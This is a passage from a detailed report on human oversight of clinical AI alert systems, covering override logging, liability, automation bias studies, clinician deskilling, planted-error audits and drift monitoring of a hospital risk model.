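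Changes in override rates over time are also hard to interpret. In Shanghai, the share of flagged prescriptions that doctors issued anyway fell from 78% in March 2024 to 60% in May. Between those months, pharmacists rewrote the dosing rule for one children's nasal spray, and flags for that spray rose from a handful a month to 3,022. The checker stopped about 85% of spray prescriptions over the year. Without the spray prescriptions, the May figure would have been roughly 76%, so most of the fall came from a change in the mix of alerts.

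### Judging whether an override was appropriate

An override is appropriate if a competent clinician could reasonably have made it with the information available at the time, whether or not it proves correct in hindsight. A nurse may sensibly dismiss an alert for a patient who looks well and has normal blood results, and that patient may still deteriorate six hours later. The hospital needs to know both whether the override was appropriate and how the patient fared. A bad outcome after an appropriate override suggests that information was missing, whereas if the override was inappropriate, the problem may lie in the nurse's training, workload or incentives.

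A hospital can estimate the share of appropriate overrides by case review:

1. Draw a random sample of dismissed alerts, accepted alerts and patients with no alert.
2. Hide the outcome and the original decision from the reviewers.
3. Have two clinicians judge separately what the patient needed, with a third to settle disagreements.
4. Compare their judgement with what the original clinician did, and then with what happened to the patient.

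The sample has to include accepted alerts because they include the false alerts that nurses failed to dismiss. Reviewers who check only dismissed alerts can find wrongful overrides, but they can't calculate the share of false alerts that nurses dismiss.

Outcomes alone are an unreliable guide to whether a nurse was right to accept or override an alert. If the response team treats a patient early and the patient never deteriorates, a true alert looks false afterwards. A ward that judged these decisions by outcomes would then penalise its nurses for accepting the alerts that helped patients most.

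Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers examine 100 dismissals and find five inappropriate, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At 95 dismissals a day, that is about 50 to 320 inappropriate overrides a month. With two reviewers each spending ten minutes a case, the review takes 33 hours. The hospital could learn more from the same hours by sampling more heavily among dismissed alerts with high scores, then weighting the results to match the full set.

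### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention that follows too many alerts, especially false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts too. The narrative review on nursing vigilance and prescribing attributes this to a shift from deliberate to quick, automatic thinking. It cites a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' own accounts, and a busy ward can both generate more alerts and tire its nurses. The invented ward has 45 alerts in each of three shifts, more than twice the 20-alert mark if one nurse handles them all.

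Staff can override an alert without being fatigued. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. It recommends tracking how many alerts each role receives, how quickly staff respond, why they override and what happens to patients. The clearest sign of fatigue would be a change in how staff respond to alerts during a shift. If a nurse spends three minutes on the first alerts and five seconds on the fortieth, and wrongful overrides rise over the same hours, the number of alerts is a likely cause.

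Hospitals can often remove much of the burden by fixing a few alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, though some of the 11 are harder to remove because they existed to meet regulatory requirements. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* calculated that an eight-hour pause after each alert would substantially reduce the number nurses receive, but the positive predictive value stayed low, so most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

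### What a log must hold

Six months after an override, could a hospital show what the clinician saw and whether they could still have changed the outcome? Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, put this question on a European Commission discussion forum and argued that many organisations can show only that an override took place. To reconstruct the decision, a log needs:

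- the model version and the cut-off in force
- the inputs the model used, with the age of each measurement
- the output and its uncertainty
- what the screen displayed, including any warnings and other alerts waiting
- when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and when the chance to act ended
- who responded, in what role, and what they did
- whether the action took effect

For the ward, an entry might record that version 3.2 gave a patient a 31% risk at 02:14, using a nine-hour-old blood result. It might also record that the nurse opened the alert at 02:21, with two other alerts waiting, and cancelled the call at 02:23, a minute before the deadline. A shorter entry, "alert cancelled, 02:23", would be accurate but would omit the old blood result, the queue and the lack of time.

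In the test pipeline, Spadacini's audit trail also holds the raw and calibrated scores, the prediction set and a code identifying the training data. The trail is enough to reconstruct the calculation, but it does not include what the screen showed or how the clinician responded. The override log would need a shared identifier to link it to the trail.

In a reply to Phiri, Royce Priem explains why the hospital has to plan for this. If the software doesn't record what the clinician saw and whether the action was still reversible at that moment, nobody can recover those facts later. Another contributor, Mototsugu Shiraki, would also record the clinician's aim, limits and reasoning for each decision. Doing that 135 times a day would bring back the friction that Spadacini wants to avoid. The software can capture nearly everything on the list above without asking the nurse anything.

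### Tamper evidence, pseudonyms and deletion

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after an accident. The usual protection is a hash, a short code calculated from the text of an entry, which changes if anyone alters even one character. If each entry also contains the previous entry's hash, changing or removing an old one breaks the chain from that point on. Spadacini keeps entries in a store that accepts additions but no edits, and seals each with a time-stamped digital signature. A signature exposes an altered entry but not necessarily a missing one, so it helps to add a chain or a running number. None of these methods can correct an entry that was wrong when it was recorded, for example because the clock was wrong or a colleague was using the nurse's login.

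The log also holds health data. Pseudonymisation replaces the patient's identity with a code and stores the link between them separately. Spadacini creates the code by hashing the hospital stay number, and meets an erasure request by deleting the link and leaving the rest of the log intact.

That design has two weak points. If stay numbers have eight digits, a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match, unless the hospital adds a secret key. Someone with access to the medical records could also probably recognise a patient from 17 clinical values, even if the code itself were secure. Deleting the link therefore may not make an entry anonymous, in which case the GDPR would still apply.

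Once a hospital deletes the link between a log entry and a patient, it can no longer use the entry in a case review, and the patient can no longer use it to support a claim for compensation. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal claims and for records that the law requires a hospital to keep. The hospital should decide before release which parts of the log these exceptions cover.

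### The draft logging standards

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for the logs that Article 12 requires: detecting risks and significant changes, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring in use. Two draft standards add detail.

According to VDE, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging in normal operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. The logs would include error details, times and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft prescribes no fixed format, so two vendors could follow it and still record overrides in ways that a hospital cannot easily compare.

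The European draft, prEN 18229-1, belongs to the same CEN and CENELEC series as the draft on human oversight and relies on the international text. Its contents list covers events that help deployers monitor a system, continual reassessment of what to log, and log protection and privacy. Its only heading on the people who review outputs is under remote biometric identification, the one use for which Article 12 requires logs to identify them. A hospital should therefore require in the contract that the product record which nurse dismissed an alert, because a compliant product may not do so.

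Neither the international nor the European draft standard on logging yet gives a provider any legal benefit under the Act. Voting on the international draft closed on 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one was out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* now gives the international text a 2026 date but still describes its European version as a final draft. The European Parliament briefing of October confirms that no harmonised logging standard existed by then.

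### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled the operators about a valve that was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve. A log that recorded only the operators' actions would have made them look careless.

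The ward's log could help or harm the nurse, depending on how much it records. An investigator who reads the full entry can see that the nurse had three minutes, three alerts and an old blood result. The short entry omits this, so the investigator sees only that the nurse cancelled a call to a patient who then died. Both entries are authentic, but the short one protects the hospital and the provider at the nurse's expense.

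In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) describe a "responsibility gap" when clinicians rely on systems they cannot verify, because it becomes unclear whether the clinician or the developer should answer for the result. They argue that responsibility has to stay with people, provided clinicians keep real authority over the output and can trace its source. They add that refusing without good reason to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors would be a professional failure. On this view, a doctor can be at fault for following AI advice or for rejecting it.

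Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's finding is the riskier choice legally when the AI turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked about 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had found the abnormality, 73% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 79% in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, 50% and 64% did.

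An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), found that doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care gave no similar protection. Both studies measured how members of the public reacted to short written cases, whereas a real court would hear expert witnesses and apply legal rules.

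These attitudes could still affect the ward. A nurse who cancels a true alert leaves a signed, time-stamped record of the mistake, while letting a false alert through risks only an unnecessary visit. It is therefore safer for the nurse to cancel less often, even when an alert looks false. A log that managers use mainly for discipline could thus lower the catch rate, just as a compulsory form might.

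European product law reduces one incentive to blame the clinician. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and another person's mistake together injure a patient, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient, although it may seek a contribution from others under national law. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. But the patient must still establish that the product was defective, and a manufacturer could argue that a model with a known 20% miss rate and clear instructions is not.

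Article 26 makes the hospital responsible for giving overseers authority and support, so the record should also cover the hospital's part, by linking the log to the staff rota and the number of alerts waiting. If calls regularly go out before the nurse has opened the alert, the hospital has evidence, before anyone is hurt, that its staffing or its ten-minute limit is at fault.

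## How reliably clinicians catch the system's errors

The nurse on the invented ward had three minutes per alert and a working cancel button, but still failed to cancel 29 of 95 false alerts. More time or a better log would not have prevented all of these mistakes, because trust, attention and skill also affect whether reviewers catch errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. A nurse might send the team to a stable patient because of an alert, or walk past a deteriorating patient because there was no alert. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

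Anchoring is a subtler failure, because the reviewer thinks about the case but starts from the system's answer. A nurse who would have estimated a patient's risk at 5% unaided might see a score of 31%, lower it to account for recent surgery and settle on 20%.

Time pressure makes both problems worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. A nurse can confirm a heart rate in seconds, but may need ten minutes with the notes to rule out sepsis. Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for a trial of physicians using a large language model (LLM), also cites fatigue on long shifts and a preference for efficiency over thoroughness.

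Over months, a reviewer may also lose the skill needed to judge a case without the system.

### Skill and readiness to object

A catch rate can rise because reviewers get better at recognising errors or because they object to more outputs of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that reviewers find some outputs more suspicious than others, and that each reviewer objects when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

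The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and zero means not at all. The position of the limit is called the criterion, *c*. A positive *c* means reluctance to object. Both follow from the catch rate *r* and the wrongful override rate *w*:

*d*′ = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*r*) + *z*(*w*)]

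Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The ward nurse, with a catch rate of 69% and a wrongful override rate of 10%, has a *d*′ of 1.79 and a *c* of 0.39. The table shows what happens if either *d*′ or *c* changes.

| Nurse | *d*′ | *c* | False alerts cancelled (of 95) | True alerts cancelled (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.79 | 0.39 | 66 | 4 |
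| More reluctant to object | 1.79 | 1.00 | 44 | 1 |
| Readier to object | 1.79 | 0 | 77 | 7 |
| Better at telling alerts apart | 2.50 | 0.39 | 77 | 2 |

The last two nurses have the same catch rate, but one cancels the calls for five more deteriorating patients a day than the other. An audit that counted only caught errors would give them the same score.

The calculation also shows why the nurse could not pass the hospital's acceptance test by being more careful. The test allowed a wrongful override rate of at most 5% and required a catch rate of at least 60%. At the nurse's present *d*′, a 5% wrongful override rate goes with a catch rate of only 56%. To pass, the nurse would need more skill or better information, such as the age of each blood result.

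Even a reviewer who is neither biased nor tired can miss most errors when errors are rare. If a share *p* of outputs is wrong, a reviewer who wants to minimize mistakes, counting missed errors and mistaken objections equally, should use the criterion *c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / *d*′. With the nurse's *d*′, that reviewer catches 81% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, 37% when a tenth are, and only 10% when one in 50 is. Objecting as readily when one output in 50 is wrong as when half are would not be sensible either, because eleven out of twelve objections would be mistaken.

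Seven in ten alerts on the ward are false, but only 10 of the 865 scores for patients without an alert are wrong. As a model improves, errors become rare in more of its output. The hospital can counteract reviewers' reluctance to object when errors are rare by telling them how much worse a missed error is than an unnecessary objection. If one output in 50 is wrong, a missed error would have to do 49 times the harm of an unnecessary objection to justify a neutral criterion, which favours neither accepting nor objecting.

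### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

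Blinded reviewers gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors. The 76.1% covers all six cases, but only three had errors in the advice. If the physicians did as well as the control group on the other three, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

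The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included one. Correct advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers removed much of the benefit.

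### Wrong advice in imaging and pathology

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical reasoning with AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

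| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion | Approximate *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The third column is the catch rate. The wrongful override rate, which is 100% minus the second column, is 18% to 20% in every group. Experience therefore made the radiologists better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones without making them reject correct ones more often. The *d*′ values, calculated here from the two columns, are probably too low, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. Even so, the least experienced radiologists barely distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones.

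Sánchez cautions that the error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Frequent errors should make readers more suspicious, which could raise the catch rate, while the lack of consequences may make them less careful, which could lower it.

People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the physicians were less accurate when the advice was inaccurate, whatever its label. Distrusting machines would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

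Clinicians can also be misled when the system fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it is directly relevant to the ten cases a day that the ward's system fails to flag.

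The AI's error rate was much lower in a pathology trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists saw an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). The pathologists' accuracy fell in 32 readings, of which 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, or one for every ten wrong predictions. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other errors, because they may have got some of those cases wrong without the AI too. But when a system is right 98% of the time, even poor review leaves few patients worse off than before.

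### Loss of skill

Clinicians need to be able to judge a case independently, both to review a system's output and to work without the system when a hospital switches it off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that this ability can decline. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without it.

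The study compared 795 unassisted procedures from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not change, so the decline appears to be in the detection of less serious growths.

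Because the study was observational, other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. That count excludes each centre's first 100 procedures after AI was introduced. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

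van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to others. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. They also raise an awkward possibility for other trials. If using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, comparing the two kinds of day will exaggerate the benefit of the AI. A 6-point drop would account for about three-quarters of the 8.1-point gain that a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials attributed to such software.

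A larger follow-up did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different product. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
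|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors' odds of finding such a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times those before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's figure of 0.69 lies outside that range. Among the inexperienced doctors, the adjusted analysis showed no lasting change, though three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *Reply to Henry and East*, which defends a separate observational study, also reports no evidence of deskilling and suggests that some doctors may have learned from the software.

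Both results can be true, because a decline confined to adenomas smaller than 5 mm would show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one. For now, skill loss is a plausible risk, and hospitals should measure it by tracking performance with and without AI separately. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend regular practice with the system switched off.

### Testing the remedies

Remedies for over-reliance can raise the catch rate, lower wrongful overrides, or improve one while worsening the other. The table gives each remedy's likely effect. The times assume the ward's 135 daily alerts, and the figures for a second nurse assume the two nurses make mistakes independently.

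| Remedy | Catch rate | Wrongful overrides | Additional staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour course | Unclear | Unclear | 400 hours once, for 20 nurses |
| Step-by-step explanation | Little change | Fewer | About 70 minutes a day |
| Reliability cue | Probably higher | Unclear | Seconds per alert |
| Own judgment recorded first | Probably higher | Possibly more | About 70 minutes a day |
| Delayed display | Probably higher | Possibly more | Little, but some decisions come later |
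| Second nurse, either can cancel | 69% to 91% | 10% to 19% | 3¼ hours a day |
| Second nurse, both must agree to cancel | 69% to 48% | 10% to 1% | 3½ hours a day |
| Two planted errors a day | Probably higher | Possibly more | 6 minutes a day |

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had taken the training course, and the planted errors still misled them. Sánchez notes that the trial can't show whether training helps, because it had no untrained group. Long experience looks more protective, though a hospital can't provide it through a short course. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at a higher training level had about a tenth of the odds of automation bias. That estimate is imprecise because the sample was so small.

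Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups that each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning. The study used errors that GPT-4 actually made.

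| Format | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked possibilities | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, and the other formats had no significant effect. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The gain seems to come from radiologists accepting more correct answers, and from the model being right slightly more often with this format (16 of 20 cases, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis). When the researchers looked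 only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was not significant.

Radiologists who were shown a ranked list of suggestions followed the first one most of the time, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues think that naming five options may make the list seem complete when it is not. Designers therefore have reason to be cautious about ranked lists, even though the format resembles good clinical practice.

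Other studies also give little reason to rely on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not cancel the harm from systematically biased advice. In the study of rare blood diseases, additional reasoning from the model did not undo the harm from biased answers.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained errors in three of the cases. As reliability cues, half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

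This is the most direct evidence here that a remedy works, but a combined score over six cases does not separate errors caught from correct outputs wrongly overridden. The trial also tested both cues together, so either one could be responsible. The traffic light is an automated output too, so if all four models make the same mistake, a green light will make a physician more confident in it.

A reviewer who writes down a view before seeing the system's output can't anchor on it. Delaying the output without requiring a written view serves the same purpose with less work, but leaves no record of what the reviewer thought. With either method, reviewers may anchor on their own first idea and dismiss good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and had minimal benefit afterwards. However, in a 2026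 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Asking the nurse to record a view on one alert in ten would take about seven minutes a day on the ward. Checking so few alerts wouldn't protect every decision, but it would show how often the score changes the nurse's mind, and in which direction.

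The effect of a second nurse depends on the rule for disagreements. If either nurse can cancel an alert, the second checks the 65 that the first let through, and together they cancel about 86 false alerts and 8 true ones. If both must agree to cancel, the second checks the 70 that the first wanted to cancel, and they cancel about 46 false alerts and, on most days, no true ones. Requiring agreement suits a ward where a missed patient matters far more than an unnecessary visit. Real gains would be smaller under either rule, because two nurses looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes.

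**Planted errors.** Planting deliberate errors makes errors more common, so reviewers have more reason to look for them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If one output in 50 is wrong, adding about 9% more cases, all containing planted errors, raises the share to one in ten. The ideal reviewer described earlier would then catch 37% of errors, up from 10%, but wrongful overrides would rise from 0.1% to 1.7%. Real reviewers may respond less, and the effect will fade if they learn to recognise the planted cases.

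### The duty to enable awareness

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only one of these remedies, in its weakest form, by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this puts the duty on the wrong party. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the bias arises at the hospital, where workload, fatigue, training and accountability affect it. The hospital has no matching duty to enable awareness, although Article 26 requires it to give overseers training and support.

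Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement, which a sentence in the manual could meet. They want the duty to require effective measures that make the bias less likely. They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

They also warn of overcorrection, in which overseers discount good outputs. A general warning tells the nurse nothing about individual alerts, so it can change the nurse's criterion for calling (*c*) but not their ability to distinguish true alerts from false ones (*d*′). If it moved the nurse to a neutral criterion, the ward would avoid 11 more unnecessary calls a day but miss calls for about three more deteriorating patients, which would be worse by the ward's own values. Showing how old each blood result is would help more,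 because the nurse could use it to tell false alerts from true ones.

Enforcement is also difficult, because to prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. For many decisions, nobody knows that. Testing clinicians with planted errors avoids this problem because the hospital already knows the right answer.

### A planted-error audit

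Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors over a month and reviewers catch 12. The catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewers may be missing most errors or catching nearly four in five. More cases narrow the range:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Review time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% | 1 hour |
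| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% | 5 hours |
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% | 10 hours |

If the pass mark is 12 out of 20 planted errors caught, a team with a true catch rate of 45% will pass about one audit in eight, and a team with a true rate of 70% will fail about one in nine. Small audits are even worse for measuring improvement. The hospital would need about 150 planted errors before a change to the screen and another 150 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. At two a day, this would take five months.

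The audit also needs to include cases where the system was right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override it. If they do so in 2 of 20 such cases, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 30%.

The main safety rule is never to alter the output for a real patient. The hospital should build each planted case from an old record with a known outcome, remove the identifying details and give it a fictitious name. Software has to intercept the reviewer's orders so that no team responds to a fictitious patient, then reveal the test immediately. It should stop inserting planted cases when real ones are waiting. It also has to keep planted cases out of patients' records, the model's training data and the figures used to monitor the model's performance.

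Planting invented cases among real ones works best where reviewers see only a screen, as in radiology, pathology or a remote monitoring centre. A ward nurse knows the patients and would spot an invented one at once, so wards have to use simulation sessions. Spain's guide also limits its deliberately wrong insulin doses to simulation. In either setting, the planted errors should come from mistakes the model has made, because reviewers may catch every absurd score an auditor invents and still miss the model's more plausible errors.

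Staff should know in advance that the hospital plants errors, though not when. Managers should use the results to judge the screen, the staffing and the training before they judge individuals, because each person's sample is small. If 200 planted errors are spread evenly over 20 nurses, each nurse sees ten, and a nurse who catches six could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

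## Monitoring, suspending and restarting a model

A nurse who reviews alerts one at a time can cancel a false one, but is unlikely to notice that the model has begun to miss twice as many patients. Detecting this change requires figures from the whole ward over days or weeks. The human in command reviews those figures and decides whether to keep the model running, restrict it, switch it off or have it retrained. To switch it off, the hospital would use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

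### From signal to decision

The earliest signs of trouble usually reveal the least about patients. The alarm levels in this table are examples for the invented ward.

| Signal | When available | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift | At once | Half as many again patients on ventilators | A change in how the inputs relate to outcomes |
| Output drift | At once | More than 170 alerts in a day | New misses that new false alerts offset |
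| Calibration | Once outcomes are known | 70 patients deteriorate when the scores predicted 50 | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Subgroup gaps | Later, because groups are small | Sensitivity 10 points lower for women | Groups that the hospital does not record |
| Outcomes | Once they are known | 20 or more missed patients in a day | Harm that the records do not capture |
| Staff reports | Any time | Three nurses report similar odd scores in a week | Failures that nobody on the ward can see |

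After an alarm, someone should first check whether the data feed works, read the notes of some affected patients and estimate how many others the problem could affect. If more elderly patients have arrived but the scores still match their outcomes, the model can keep running. If it fails only for patients who have had surgery, the hospital can restrict it to other patients. If nobody can tell how far the fault extends, suspending the model is safer. Retraining makes sense when patients or care have changed permanently, but it won't fix a broken laboratory feed.

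In the laboratory fault described earlier, the ward's alerts fell from 135 a day to 125 while missed patients doubled from 10 to 20. The daily alert count has a standard deviation of about 11 from chance alone. A control chart typically flags results more than three standard deviations from the average, so it would not flag 125. The daily count of missed patients has a standard deviation of only about 3, so a chart of misses would usually flag the doubling within a day or two of the outcomes becoming known. Real wards vary more than this. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that many of these charts were designed for factories, where data are far more uniform.

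### Two measures of drift

The Population Stability Index (PSI) compares the mix of patients now with the mix that the hospital expected, usually from the training data. For each category, *e* is the expected share and *a* the actual share:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose 30% of patients in the training data were on a ventilator and 45% of current patients are. Ventilated patients contribute 0.15 × ln(0.45/0.30), or 0.061, and the others contribute −0.15 × ln(0.55/0.70), or 0.036. The total is 0.097, just under the usual alarm level of 0.1. A rise to 46% would give 0.110 and trigger the alarm. Most intensive care doctors would consider either rise a major change.

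The 0.1 level is a convention that isn't adjusted for sample size. If a hospital sorts 90 patients into ten age bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1. With 1,000 patients, the average is about 0.01. The index also gives the same result whether the model relies heavily on a variable or barely uses it.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) monitors a stream of numbers such as risk scores. It keeps a window of recent values, splits it at many different points, and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals a change and discards the older values. The window grows while the scores are stable, which makes smaller changes detectable, and shrinks after a change. The hospital therefore does not have to decide in advance whether to compare days or months. But because ADWIN compares averages,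 it can miss a fault that raises some patients' scores and lowers others' by the same amount.

### Spadacini's simulation

Spadacini tested ADWIN on the risk scores and the PSI on the inputs of the intensive care model trained on MIMIC-IV, with a check every 15 minutes. The simulation altered how many patients in the 2017 to 2019 records were marked as ventilated, to imitate changes in care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both measures detected the shift within 48 hours of simulated operation.

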